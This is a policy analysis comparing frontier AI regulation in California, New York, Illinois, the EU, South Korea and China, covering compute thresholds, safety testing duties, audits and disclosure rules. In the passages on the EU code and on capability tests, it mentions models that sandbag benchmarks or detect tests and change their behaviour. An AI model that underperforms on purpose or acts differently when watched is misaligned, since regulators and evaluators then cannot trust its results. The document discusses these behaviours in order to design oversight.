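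Compute is still useful as a legal test because developers can estimate it before training starts and it is expensive enough to exclude most small companies. An Nvidia H100 chip running at 40% of its peak speed performs about 4×10^14 operations per second. At that rate, 10^26 operations take about 70 million chip-hours, which would cost around $140 million at $2 per chip-hour.

### Counting the operations for one model

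The usual estimate of training compute is 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters (the learned numbers in a model) and D is the number of tokens, or pieces of text, in its training data. For each token, training takes about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and four more to calculate how to adjust the parameters.

Take a model with 4×10^11 parameters, trained on 1.5×10^13 tokens:

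6 × (4×10^11) × (1.5×10^13) = 3.6×10^25 operations

This is close to the size of Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024. The model's training compute is well above the EU's limit but only about a third of the American one. SB 53 does not cover the developer if it has never trained a larger model.

Suppose the developer uses another 7×10^25 operations on reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good answers. The total rises to 1.06×10^26, so the model crosses the American limit only if the later training counts.

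California's definition of training computation includes the original run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications", according to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page. New York and Illinois should also count this later training if METR is right that their tests match California's. South Korea's Article 32 refers to the cumulative computation used for training, which most naturally includes later rounds.

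The AI Act also uses a cumulative total, which under its recitals includes fine-tuning and the computing used to generate synthetic training data. In this example, the extra training makes no difference in the EU because the model was already over the limit.

These definitions matter more than they did in 2023, when developers used most of their compute on the original training run. A law that counted only that run would leave out two-thirds of the training compute in this example.

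### A company with little revenue

If the company that used 1.06×10^26 operations to train this model had only $80 million in revenue last year, it would be a frontier developer under SB 53 but not a large one. It would have to report critical safety incidents and protect whistleblowers, but it would not have to write a safety framework. In the EU it would still have the same basic duties as Google, and its revenue would not affect whether it met South Korea's test.

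The revenue test is meant to protect startups, but a company that can spend about $150 million on computing for one model is not small in the ordinary sense, even if it has no product to sell. A research laboratory with billions of dollars in funding and no sales could train the world's most capable model without having to publish a framework. California's test also uses revenue from the previous calendar year, so a company whose sales surge in February does not become a large developer until the following January.

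Brookings reports a concern that companies might also organize their businesses to keep their revenue below $500 million. Counting affiliates' revenue makes this harder, since a parent company cannot avoid the threshold by putting its laboratory in a subsidiary.

### Building on another company's open-weight model

An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download and train further. If one company releases the original model, trained with 3.6×10^25 operations, and another downloads it and adds the 7×10^25 operations of reinforcement learning, the finished model is identical to the one in the earlier example, but neither company is a frontier developer under SB 53.

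The gap comes from the way the law defines a developer. The finished model probably counts as a frontier model, because its total computing is above 10^26 operations. But a company is a frontier developer only if it has itself used, or intends to use, more than that amount. One company used 3.6×10^25 and the other 7×10^25, so neither qualifies, however high its revenue.

The EU handles this case better. Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies a model generally becomes its provider if the modification uses more than a third of the original's compute. A third of 3.6×10^25 is 1.2×10^25, so the second company is well over the threshold. The AI Act exempts open-source models from some of its documentation rules, but not if they have systemic risk.

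The one-third rule also has a gap, because a company could add 10^25 operations of training to an existing model without becoming its provider, even though that much training would bring a new model to the EU's limit.

California's vetoed bill had a separate test for modified models. Under the text in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, a fine-tuned version of a covered model would also have been covered if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million and used enough compute. From 2027, a state agency would have set the compute threshold. Unlike SB 53, the bill would have covered a company that did extensive work on someone else's frontier model. It would not have covered the example here, because the original model was below the limit.

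| Case | European Union | California, New York and Illinois | South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large company, 3.6×10^25 operations | Covered | Not covered | Below the limit |
| Same company adds 7×10^25 | Covered | Covered, including the framework duty | Above the limit |
| Same total, but $80 million in revenue | Covered | Incident reports and whistleblower protection, but no framework | Above the limit |
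| One company trains the original and another adds 7×10^25 | The second company is covered for the finished model | Neither company is covered | Above the limit; probably the duty of whoever supplies the finished system |

In China, coverage would depend on the service in every case. A company with a popular public chatbot would have to file or register it, regardless of the company's revenue or who trained the model.

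### When training becomes more efficient

A fixed compute limit works only while developers need roughly the same amount of computing to produce a given level of ability, and they now need much less. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10^26 operations. He attributes most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms, and says that public estimates of Claude's training compute have usually been too high.

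*backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, cites a clarification that the figure includes reinforcement learning and other work after the original training run. So Anthropic did not get a low figure by leaving out later training.

In a reply on the same page, Vladimir Nesov applies this to Claude Fable 5, one of the two models that the US government restricted in June 2026. If Fable 5 took 3×10^26 operations, and methods have since become three times as efficient, a developer could now match it with 10^26. Both numbers are guesses, but they illustrate how quickly a limit can lose its purpose. One more threefold gain would bring the requirement down to 3.3×10^25, far below the American limit, and another would bring it to 1.1×10^25, just above the EU's.

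The EU's lower limit therefore gives regulators more time, but it has the same weakness, since some competitive models already fall below it. DeepSeek-V3, which competed with leading models when it appeared in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token. Its developer trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. Applied to the active parameters, the formula gives about 3.3×10^24 operations, a third of the EU's limit. The AI Office could still designate such a model, but it would have to notice the model and justify the decision.

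Efficiency gains also make it easier to avoid the law on purpose. Brookings describes a worry about a "regulatory cliff", where companies keep training compute just below 10^26 operations to escape the duties above it. That would have meant giving up a good deal of capability in 2023, but it now seems to mean giving up much less.

### Whether an earlier model keeps a developer bound

Anthropic is very likely still bound by SB 53. The law defines a frontier developer as someone who "has trained, or initiated the training of" a frontier model. The definition has no expiry date, so one model above the limit is enough to keep a developer covered. Kaplan's statement covers only "most" models, and Nesov thinks the larger Mythos and Fable models are probably among the exceptions. Anthropic also has a separate compliance framework for SB 53, which suggests that it considers itself covered.

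But a law that still covers a developer does not necessarily cover its later models. SB 53 requires a framework for the developer's frontier models and a summary of risk assessments when it releases a new one. A Claude model trained with 9×10^25 operations is not a frontier model under the law, so Anthropic could release it without the summary, even if it is more capable than the model that first took Anthropic over the limit. If Kaplan's figures are right, this may be true of most Claude models released in 2026.

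Developers can use a large model to train a smaller one, a technique called distillation. SB 53 does not specify whether the large model's compute then counts toward the smaller model's total. The original version of New York's RAISE Act expressly covered models distilled from a frontier model if they cost more than $5 million, but lawmakers later replaced its text with one based on California's.

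The EU and South Korea test each model or system separately, so a developer's earlier model above the limit does not bring in a later one below it. This matters little in the EU for now, because the EU limit is a tenth of the American one. The American states have a harder time covering a new competitor that reaches the same capabilities without ever passing 10^26 operations, because it has no earlier model that would bring it under the rules.

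### Testing capabilities instead

The most direct solution is to cover models according to what they can do. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which Governor Newsom commissioned after vetoing SB 1047, leaned toward this approach. According to *California's New Roadmap for Frontier AI Policy*, a summary by the law firm Farella Braun + Martel, the report argued that fixed limits can miss dangerous small models and burden harmless large ones. The report proposed considering a model's capabilities, who has access to it, where people use it and how it behaves in adversarial testing. A small model that helps people write malware would then get more scrutiny than a large one that analyzes business data.

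This test is much closer to the concern, and better algorithms do not weaken it, but it is much harder to turn into a rule. A developer finds out whether it is covered only after training and testing the model, so it may take some of the risks before it knows it has safety duties. It also has a reason to test badly, since a weak result would exempt it from the law. And because some models can detect tests and change their behavior, even an honest developer could get the wrong answer.

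In the federal review that Trump set up in June 2026, the government runs a capability test itself, which reduces the problem of developers assessing their own models. But the benchmark is classified, so companies cannot prepare for it.

Kaplan's article discusses pretraining loss, a measure somewhere between compute and capability. It shows how well a model predicts text after its original training run, and a lower loss means better predictions. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed that laboratories adopt common limits based partly on loss and not cross them until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Loss falls with better algorithms as well as more compute, so it would capture much of the progress that a compute limit misses.

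The loss figure does not reflect reinforcement learning. In the example above, it would not change when the developer added 7×10^25 operations, even if those operations produced all of the model's dangerous skills. Pachocki proposed loss as a way for companies to pace themselves, and it would not work alone as a legal test of coverage.

### Covering the company instead of the model

Another approach is to decide which companies are covered and then apply the duties to all their advanced models. SB 53 already does the first part. Extending its framework and reporting duties to a large frontier developer's later models, regardless of training compute, would close the gap shown by Kaplan's figures and cover models that a company never releases. The obvious drawback is paperwork for trivial models, which lawmakers could limit by exempting models clearly weaker than the company's best.

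Spending is a better test than revenue for deciding which companies to cover, because a laboratory with no customers still has to pay for chips and researchers. In its 2025 proposal for a transparency law, Anthropic suggested annual research or capital spending of about $1 billion as a possible threshold. This test would still miss a small company that built a dangerous model cheaply, and efficiency gains will make such companies more common.

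California may go much further. In November 2026, Newsom's office released recommendations for baseline standards that all AI companies would have to follow (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). These standards would answer Newsom's objection that SB 1047 left out small, specialized models. They would also apply to thousands of companies whose products pose no severe risk, so the baseline would probably have to be undemanding, with stricter duties for a smaller group that lawmakers would need some way to choose.

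### Who can move the limits

Governments can also keep compute limits and adjust them as methods improve. The AI Act requires the Commission to amend its thresholds when necessary, for example because of algorithmic improvements. South Korea's government can adjust its limits by decree, but California's Department of Technology can only recommend changes. Its recommendations are annual, and the first are due by 1 January 2027.

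Letting officials set the limit is faster, a large advantage when a threefold gain in efficiency can make a limit obsolete. But officials can also quietly raise the limit under pressure from industry. Frequent changes also make planning harder, since a company may start training a model below one limit and finish above another. Requiring officials to publish their evidence and give notice would reduce both problems, but would also slow their decisions.

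The department's instructions favor simple tests that developers can apply before training and outsiders can verify. A compute limit is simple and can be applied before training, but it is harder for outsiders to verify, as Kaplan's remark about public estimates shows. Capability tests would, at a minimum, be hard to apply before training. California will therefore probably keep a compute limit in some form.

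There are arguments for moving the limit in either direction. The department must keep the definition of a frontier model focused on models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development", so it could justify raising the limit if the leading companies go back to much larger training runs. But to cover every model that could help someone make a biological weapon, the limit has to fall as such models become cheaper to train. If the computation needed to train them falls threefold each year, the limit would have to drop from 10^26 operations to about 10^25 within two years, and the cost of reaching it would fall from about $140 million to about $15 million. Many more companies could afford that, including some with no safety staff.

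The best available design is probably a low compute threshold that flags models for review, with officials able to exempt harmless models and add dangerous ones that fall below it. The EU's law already has this structure. It depends on an AI Office with enough staff and technical skill to use its discretion, while California's fixed threshold requires very little of either.

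## Writing the duty to test for safety

The companies that signed the White House commitments in 2023 promised "internal and external" red-teaming, but the commitments did not specify how thorough the tests should be or who counts as external. Governments have filled these gaps differently. The EU's code of practice describes how to run a good test, China sets pass rates, and the US states mostly hold each developer to the tests in its own framework.

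### Which risks developers must test for

The EU code and the laws of California, New York and Illinois name three of the same dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons; cyberattacks; and loss of control over a model. CSIS found the first two in every US bill it compared, and loss of control in most of them.

The EU code and California's law agree less on cyberattacks than they seem to. The code's definition, which appears in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, includes making large, sophisticated attacks much easier for malicious people, for instance by automating the search for software flaws. California's definition covers a cyberattack only if the model carries it out without meaningful human oversight. A model might let one mediocre hacker, who supervises every step, do the work of an expert team. A signatory of the EU code has to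 test for that risk, but a developer in California probably doesn't unless its own framework includes it.

The EU also lists harmful manipulation, which means distorting the beliefs or behavior of large populations or powerful decision-makers. The state laws omit this and instead list murder, assault, extortion and theft by a model acting on its own.

The states also count only incidents large enough to meet their definition of a catastrophe, so a developer could decide not to test for repeated smaller attacks. Signatories of the EU code have to estimate how likely and how severe each risk is, and the code sets no minimum number of victims.

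China's national standard lists the most risks, 31, but most of them concern what a chatbot writes. The 31 risks fall into five groups: content that violates core socialist values, discrimination, commercial violations such as copyright infringement, violations of people's rights, and unreliable answers in services where accuracy is critical.

| Risk | EU code | California, New York and Illinois | China's national standard |
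|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN weapons | Named | Named, for expert-level help | Not a separate risk |
| Cyberattacks | Named, including attacks that people direct | Named, if the model acts without meaningful oversight | Not a separate risk |
| Loss of control | Named | Named | Not a separate risk |
| Mass manipulation | Named | Not named | Covered only through rules on content, such as false information |
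| Murder, assault, extortion or theft by a model | Not named | Named | Not a separate risk |
| Illegal or discriminatory content | Only if the company identifies it as a systemic risk | Not named | The main subject |

### What the EU code counts as a good test

The AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them using state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, but the code, rather than the Act, describes those methods. A company might, for instance, build a practice network to test whether its model can break into a corporate computer network.

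The test needs internal validity, as the glossary of the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* defines it, so the result must be accurate for the practice network. The company must run the test enough times to rule out luck and keep the solutions out of the model's training data. The test also needs external validity, so that the result is informative about real networks. The company could support this by documenting how the practice network differs from a real one. Other researchers should also be able to reproduce the result, which the company could make possible by, for example, securely giving its code and data to the AI Office.

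The company has to try hard to make the model succeed at the tests. Its testers must at least match the methods of the attackers the company is worried about, so if criminals could connect the model to hacking software, the testers should do the same. They must also guard against "sandbagging", where a model deliberately does worse on a test than it could. The company has to test its safeguards too, including against people trying to get round them.

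Testers inside and outside the company need adequate access to the model. Where appropriate, this includes its internal calculations, its written reasoning and a version with the fewest safeguards, often called a "helpful-only" model. Testing this version matters because a model that refuses to write attack code may still be able to write it, and someone who stole the model could train it to stop refusing. Testers should also get the company's standing instructions to the model, relevant training data and the results of earlier tests.

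The code gives 20 business days as an example of enough testing time for most risks and methods. METR describes this as a recommendation. A company that allowed only five days would not automatically break the code, but it would need a good explanation for the shorter test.

The company must also provide enough computing power for long and repeated runs, enough staff, and engineers who can find bugs or refusals that make the model look less capable than it is. The testing team must have both technical skill and knowledge of the risk. Signs that a tester is qualified include a relevant doctorate or three years of relevant work.

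Companies must carry out a full assessment before the model goes on the EU market. During development, they run lighter tests at points they choose in advance, such as whenever training compute reaches a certain level.

Much of this depends on what "adequate" means, and the code lets each company set the pass mark in its own framework. But the code makes it much harder to present a weak test as a serious one, because the AI Office can ask how many times the company ran the test, which version of the model it tested and how long the testers had.

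### Outside evaluators under the EU code

The first draft of the code, from November 2024, called for independent expert testing of these models before deployment, "such as by the AI Office and appropriate third-party evaluators" (quoted in The Decoder's *EU AI Office proposes external testing for large scale models*). The final version still requires outside evaluators, but it allows two exemptions and no longer names the AI Office as an evaluator.

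Industry groups fought the requirement throughout the drafting. They argued that the AI Act lets a company choose between internal and external testing, and some wanted the code to accept bug bounties and outside research after release instead. CSIS reports that Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chaired the code's working group on technical risk mitigation, took the other side, insisting that companies should not "grade their own homework".

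Industry is right that the act leaves open whether developers must use external testers. But the act requires state-of-the-art methods, and it is reasonable to think that these include a check by someone with no stake in the result. By the end of 2024, half of the White House signatories had already published evidence of external red-teaming.

Under the code, an independent evaluator can't depend on the company financially, operationally or through its management, and must be free to reach its own conclusions. A small testing firm that earned most of its income from one developer probably wouldn't qualify. The company also can't store or analyze the evaluators' prompts or the model's answers without the evaluators' permission. Otherwise, the company could train its next model on the test questions.

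Outside testing continues after release. Companies must give a suitable number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version of a model on the market and to a version with the fewest safeguards. Companies can't retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules.

One exemption applies when a company can't find a qualified evaluator. The company must have started looking early, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, and must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the model's risks are acceptable. This exemption is understandable because few organizations can do the work, but a company might also fail to find an evaluator because it offered poor terms.

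### The exemption for similarly safe models

The other exemption covers models that are "similarly safe or safer" compared with an earlier reference model, which the company chooses. The reference model must either have completed the code's full risk assessment or have been on the market before the code appeared in July 2025, and there must be no other reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. The company must also know enough about the reference model's design, abilities and safeguards, which the code assumes is true for the company's own models.

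The company then compares the new model with the reference model, separately for each risk. It must not foresee any materially different way in which the new model could cause harm. The new model must score no higher than the reference on quick benchmarks of general ability and of abilities relevant to the risk, although the company may ignore minor increases that don't materially raise the risk. There must also be no known differences that would make the new model materially more dangerous. Because each risk is compared separately, a model could need outside testing for cyberattacks but not for biological weapons.

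This makes sense for a smaller or cheaper version of an existing model, where a month of outside testing would reveal little. A new model that is more capable than any existing one should rarely qualify, because its benchmark scores will be higher.

This exemption is weak because the company makes the comparison itself. It needs only quick benchmarks and its own judgment, so the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) is too generous when it describes the exempt models as "already proven comparably safe". A model that sandbagged (deliberately underperformed) on the benchmarks could score low enough to qualify. A model from before July 2025 can also serve as the reference even if it never went through the code's assessment.

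Companies could also try to repeatedly use the allowance for minor increases, with each model slightly more capable than the last. The code seems to limit this, because a newer model can become a reference model only after a full assessment. If a reference model loses its status, the company has six months to find another or complete the tests it skipped.

### State laws that leave the test to the developer

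California's SB 53 has no equivalent of these rules, because it requires a large developer only to follow its own description of how it assesses risks. The Illinois law uses the same structure, but METR concludes that it makes the assessments themselves compulsory because developers must disclose the results. None of the three states specifies what an assessment must involve.

Suppose one company promises in its framework to give its model a multiple-choice quiz on virology, and another promises a month-long trial in which novices attempt laboratory work with and without the model's help. Both companies can comply with SB 53 by doing what they promised. The quiz alone would probably not satisfy the EU code, because a model's quiz score is a poor guide to whether it could help someone do laboratory work.

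California's approach lets a company replace a test that has become too easy without waiting for lawmakers. SB 53 also requires each framework to describe how the company incorporates national and international standards and industry best practices. If testing standards develop, a company that ignores them will at least have difficulty writing this part of its framework.

A state attorney general can't challenge a test for being too easy if the company ran it as described. The EU code comes closer to what people expect from a duty to test because it gives the AI Office grounds to object to the test itself.

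### What China's security assessment measures

The numbers in China's assessment come from TC260's technical document of February 2024. Under that document, a company builds a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering all 31 risks. The bank needs at least 50 questions for each risk in the groups on socialist values and discrimination, and at least 20 for each of the others.

The company then draws at least 1,000 questions at random, puts them to its chatbot and has people check the answers. At least 90% must be acceptable. The company repeats the test with keyword filters and again with a classifier (a model that sorts content automatically), using the same minimum sample and pass rate.

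Two smaller banks, of at least 500 questions each, test when the chatbot refuses to answer. The company draws at least 300 questions from each bank. The first contains questions the chatbot should refuse, and it must refuse at least 95% of those drawn. The second contains questions it should answer, on subjects such as Chinese culture, history and people's health, and it may refuse no more than 5%. Without the second test, a company could pass by making its chatbot refuse anything that sounded sensitive.

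These are the clearest pass marks in any of the rules compared here, but they are averages, so a chatbot can pass despite a serious failure. If a risk has 20 questions in a bank of 2,000, about ten will appear in a sample of 1,000. A chatbot could get all ten wrong and lose only one percentage point. That may be tolerable for misleading advertising, but one complete set of instructions for a biological weapon could be disastrous.

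*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* takes the standard's exact thresholds as a sign that regulators are willing to impose "capability-based" safety standards. This seems a little optimistic, because the pass rates measure what a chatbot outputs with its safeguards in place. A chatbot that could explain how to make a nerve agent but reliably refuses to would do well on these tests. The EU code would have testers remove the refusals to find out what the model can explain without them.

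Chinese institutions can run tests of that sort. In November 2025, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government-affiliated research institute, reported on 15 code-writing models from Zhipu, DeepSeek and Qwen. It rated two as high risk. One concern was how often people without professional training could use a model to produce complete attack code. DeepSeek has reportedly tested its own models for self-replication and hacking but has not published the results. A regulator that wanted to add severe risks to the filing process could therefore build on some existing tests.

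### Why two states dropped outside checks and Illinois kept them

In the United States, lawmakers have argued mostly about whether to require an outside check. SB 53 briefly included such a requirement, following a proposal from Governor Newsom's expert group, and CSIS takes its removal as a sign that there was no clear agreement on how to handle the issue. New York's RAISE Act began with a similar requirement, which lawmakers removed after what CSIS calls "fierce opposition".

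Both laws now require developers only to disclose whether and how they use outside assessors. A pending bill in Massachusetts takes the same approach. Michigan's H.B. 4668 would require outside checks, but it is not close to passing, and CSIS expects it could lose that requirement too.

Illinois probably succeeded partly because it acted later. By the time Governor Pritzker signed SB 315 in July 2026, large developers already had to publish and follow frameworks in California and were preparing to do so in New York, so adding an annual audit was a smaller step than it would have been a year earlier. Anthropic's Mythos had also drawn much more attention to the dangers of frontier models. The Illinois law gives companies until 2028 to prepare and lets them protect their secrets during the audit, which probably made it easier to accept.

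### How the Illinois audit will work

The yearly audits begin on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large developer, whichever is later. According to METR, the auditor must be competent in frontier model safety and follow generally accepted auditing standards. Accountants developed those standards mainly for financial statements. An auditor can learn from them how to gather evidence, but not much about how to judge a test of a model's biological weapons risk.

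The company must provide everything reasonably necessary for the audit. It can make the auditor read sensitive documents on its premises, restrict copying and require a confidentiality agreement. The audit covers the law's rules on both frameworks and transparency reports. The auditor judges compliance, recommends corrections and assesses the company's internal controls. The audit report must also explain the auditor's methods and handling of conflicts of interest, and the lead auditor must sign it.

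The company sends a redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and its attorney general, who can request access to the full report. It must keep the full report while the model is in use and for five years afterward.

### A developer that passes the audit with a dangerous model

This is a compliance audit, so a company can pass it and still release a dangerous model. Suppose a company's framework promises one biological weapons test of 300 multiple-choice questions and requires extra safeguards if a model scores above 80%. A new model scores 72%. The company records the score, publishes the required summary and releases the model without the safeguards. The auditor checks each step and correctly reports that the company complied.

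An outside evaluator then asks people with no laboratory training to carry out a harmless procedure that requires many of the same skills as making a dangerous virus. Most of those who use the model succeed, while almost nobody in a comparison group with only a search engine does. The model has failed a test of its safety, but the auditor made no mistake, because the law required the auditor to check only whether the company used the 300 questions as promised, not whether they were a good measure of the danger.

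Conversely, a developer that skipped a promised test of a harmless model would have to explain the violation in its audit.

An auditor can still find things an evaluator would miss. An evaluator may see a model for only a few weeks, while an auditor can read a year of records and discover that the company tested one version and released another, or left out an unfavorable result. The two checks work best together, but if a state can have only one, testing the model addresses the danger more directly, especially where companies write their own frameworks.

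### Auditors without rules in the White House accord

The White House accord of September 2026 calls for auditors to assess whether a company's safety controls work, a harder task than Illinois sets its auditors. According to Mascellino, the controls include monitoring for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks. To assess them properly, an auditor would have to test the controls as well as read the records.

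But Desai points out that the accord doesn't define who is qualified to audit, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest, so two companies could keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. In one of her examples, an audit firm agrees to examine only a narrow set of controls, which it may have helped design, and issues a favorable report. Customers may take the report as an endorsement of the whole system. Desai wants auditors to disclose their commercial relationships before they start, use defined criteria and submit to independent quality reviews.

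Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), by another professional auditor, makes a similar case and argues that a credible market also protects careful auditors from being undercut by careless ones. Both critics have a financial interest in the outcome. Strict accreditation rules would bring business to Desai's firm, Schellman, and keep out some competitors, possibly including small research groups that test models very well but have never carried out a formal audit. Desai accepts that the work needs both technical evaluators and assurance professionals, and favors accreditation only "where appropriate".

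Defenders of the accord can reply that rules may still come, since the signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop standards and best practices. They can also argue that fixed rules could lock in poor methods while the field is still learning how to assess these controls. That is a fair reason not to prescribe particular tests, but a much weaker reason to avoid rules on conflicts of interest, which don't depend on the state of AI research. Illinois and the drafters of the EU code, neither of which sells audits, both decided they needed such rules.

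The timetable makes the problem more urgent. Under the dates Stan lists, each company must hire its auditor a month before its minimum internal standards for the controls are due. An auditor that starts in December could easily help write the standards it will later use to judge the company, which is close to the conflict Desai describes. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI accepted a definition of independence when they signed the EU code's safety chapter, and they could apply it to their American auditors without waiting for the White House to write one.

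## Writing the duty to share information

A safety test does little good if only the developer sees the result. In the pledges of 2023 and 2024, companies promised to share information with the public, governments and other developers, but made no promises about employees who disclose a danger. Lawmakers have since specified in detail what developers must tell the public and governments, and have protected some employees from retaliation. Sharing between developers remains voluntary.

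### Reports to the public

The White House signatories promised a public report with each significant release, but few published safety evaluations for severe risks. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires developers to publish a report before or when they deploy a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an old one. A large developer must also summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and what else it did to follow its framework. It can put all of this in the system card it would probably have published anyway. New York and Illinois copied the duty, and Illinois also requires the summaries to be machine-readable so that developers' claims are easier to verify.

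Frontier developers with revenue of $500 million or less have to publish only a way to contact them, the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses and any restrictions. Such a company could release one of the world's most capable models without telling the public whether the model can help someone make a weapon.

Under SB 53, deploying a model means making it available to a third party for use, so releasing it to a few chosen partners also triggers the report. Giving outsiders access mainly to evaluate the model doesn't trigger it, and neither does using the model inside the company.

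The EU code requires developers to publish less. Under the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), signatories publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risks. Signatories make that judgment first, and they can skip the summary for a model that counts as similarly safe to an earlier one.

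But the code protects outside evaluators' ability to publish their findings, which SB 53 doesn't. When independent evaluators study a model already on the market, the company normally can't delay or block publication for more than 30 business days after it learns of their findings. It can do so for longer only in exceptional cases, for instance if publication would materially increase the risk. Security researchers often do something similar, giving a software maker time to fix a flaw before they publish it.

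### The OECD questionnaire

In countries without such laws, the public depends more on voluntary reports. In 2024 the G7 asked the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, to find a way to monitor how organizations apply the Hiroshima code (UK government, *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima Artificial Intelligence Process*, 2024). The OECD tested a questionnaire with 20 organizations in 10 countries and launched it in February 2025.

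The questionnaire's seven sections cover how an organization identifies and evaluates risks, manages them and secures its systems, reports publicly on those systems, governs itself and handles incidents, marks AI-generated content, invests in safety research, and serves wider human interests. Organizations answer in their own words, and the OECD publishes the answers and encourages annual updates. It does not endorse or certify participants, according to CADE's *OECD introduces reporting system for G7 Hiroshima AI code of conduct implementation*.

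Thirteen companies committed to reporting at the launch, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to Digital Policy Alert's *OECD launched framework to monitor application of the G7 Hiroshima AI Code*. Meta and xAI did not. In the first round, 19 organizations submitted reports, which the OECD's *A milestone in international AI transparency* announced as the scheme's first tangible result. The organizations ranged from frontier developers to telecommunications companies and educational institutions.

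The OECD's first comparison of the reports found that many organizations were developing more sophisticated ways to evaluate and reduce risks, including adversarial testing and AI-assisted tools (EACCNY's *OECD finds growing transparency efforts among leading AI developers* reprints the announcement). The reports are useful for what the OECD's *Shaping trustworthy AI* calls "peer learning", since a company can see how others approach the same problem. They are much less useful as evidence of how safely developers behave, because the organizations chose to take part and described their own practices. If a company's report leaves out a precaution that another company describes, a reader can't tell whether the first company takes it. Wang and colleagues had the same difficulty when they scored the White House commitments.

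The OECD (2026) launched a second version of its Hiroshima reporting framework in May 2026, aimed particularly at small and medium-sized companies. It also covers companies that deploy AI without developing large models. More than 50 companies had pledged to complete the questionnaire by then, according to a separate OECD (2026) announcement. Reports submitted by 1 September will feed into the next review, according to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*.

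Wider participation may spread good habits, but it does little to reveal the most serious risks. Companies are unlikely to disclose much about biological weapons tests on a form that a small software company can complete easily. The reports also describe an organization's general practices, while the state laws require a report on each new frontier model.

### Reports to governments

The EU code turns the White House signatories' vague promise to share information with governments into a detailed duty. Signatories to the code must give the AI Office their full framework within five business days of approving it, and a report on each model by the time the model goes on the market.

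In the model report, the company explains why it considers the risks acceptable and what could invalidate that reasoning. The report includes all the test results relevant to understanding those risks, with at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test, so officials can see what the model did as well as its score. The company must also describe the limitations of its safeguards and how it plans to develop the model over the next six months. For its most capable models, it normally updates the report at least every six months, and sooner if something seriously undermines its case that the risks are acceptable.

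The code keeps the AI Office well informed, but it does not create a period of review before release. A company can submit its report on the day it releases the model. If the office considers the company to be acting in good faith, the full report can arrive up to 15 business days later, as long as the company promptly sends an interim version with its reasons for going ahead.

California's law is distinctive in covering models that a company uses only internally. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses, a large developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. A company may use a model for months before releasing it, or never release it, so these summaries can cover risks that would not appear in any public report.

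An earlier version of SB 53 would have made companies publish these assessments, according to the California State Assembly, but a late change made them confidential. The statute exempts the summaries from public-records requests and lets only officials with a "specific need to know" see them, although Gluck's comparison of the state laws describes them as public. The summaries also aren't on California's list of reports that officials may forward to the governor, the legislature or the federal government.

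The New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026), which amended the RAISE Act, gives officials somewhat more control. A company that wants a different reporting schedule needs the state office's agreement, and the office may pass the summaries to other government bodies. But officials in both states receive only the company's summary, while the AI Office receives the test results.

### Redactions and who can check them

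The three state laws let a developer redact published documents to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. The developer must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing the secret, so readers should at least be able to tell that something is missing. It must also keep the original for five years.

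California has not yet assigned anyone to compare the redacted version with the original, although Singer and colleagues call SB 53's approach "trust but verify" in their Carnegie Endowment report on the law. The attorney general could probably obtain the original in a lawsuit, but would first need some reason to suspect a problem.

Illinois will partly fill this gap from 2028 by letting the independent auditor read the originals. State officials may see less than the auditor, because the act allows redactions in the copy of the audit report that they can request. However, the act also exempts unredacted audit reports that officials hold from public-records requests, so lawmakers evidently expected them to have some.

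In the EU, a signatory may cut material from its public summary to protect its safeguards or sensitive commercial information. The public may therefore learn less than in California, but the AI Office already has the full version and can check whether the cuts were reasonable.

The EU code allows companies to redact parts of the model report if national security laws that bind them require it. This could matter for American developers, since the US government tests some models against a classified benchmark of hacking abilities. If the results are also classified, the AI Office might never receive them.

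### Sharing between developers

Information about a weakness can be more useful to another developer than to the public, because a trick that defeats one company's safeguards often works on other companies' models. The companies that signed the White House commitments promised to work toward sharing such information, and about half published evidence of doing so.

AI developers share safety information with one another mainly through the Frontier Model Forum. In March 2025 the forum announced that its members had signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. The exchanges are confidential, so outsiders can't judge how much the companies tell one another. The forum also doesn't include every important developer. xAI, Mistral and the leading Chinese companies weren't members when the agreement began.

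Competition law limits what members can safely discuss. American and European law both prohibit agreements between rivals that restrict competition, and exchanging commercially sensitive information can contribute to such an agreement. Warning a rival about a particular trick is probably safe, but telling it that a failed test will delay a release by two months is riskier because it also reveals commercial plans. If several companies agreed to hold back their models until they had all fixed the problem, a competition authority might see this as an agreement to restrict supply, even if they were acting out of caution.

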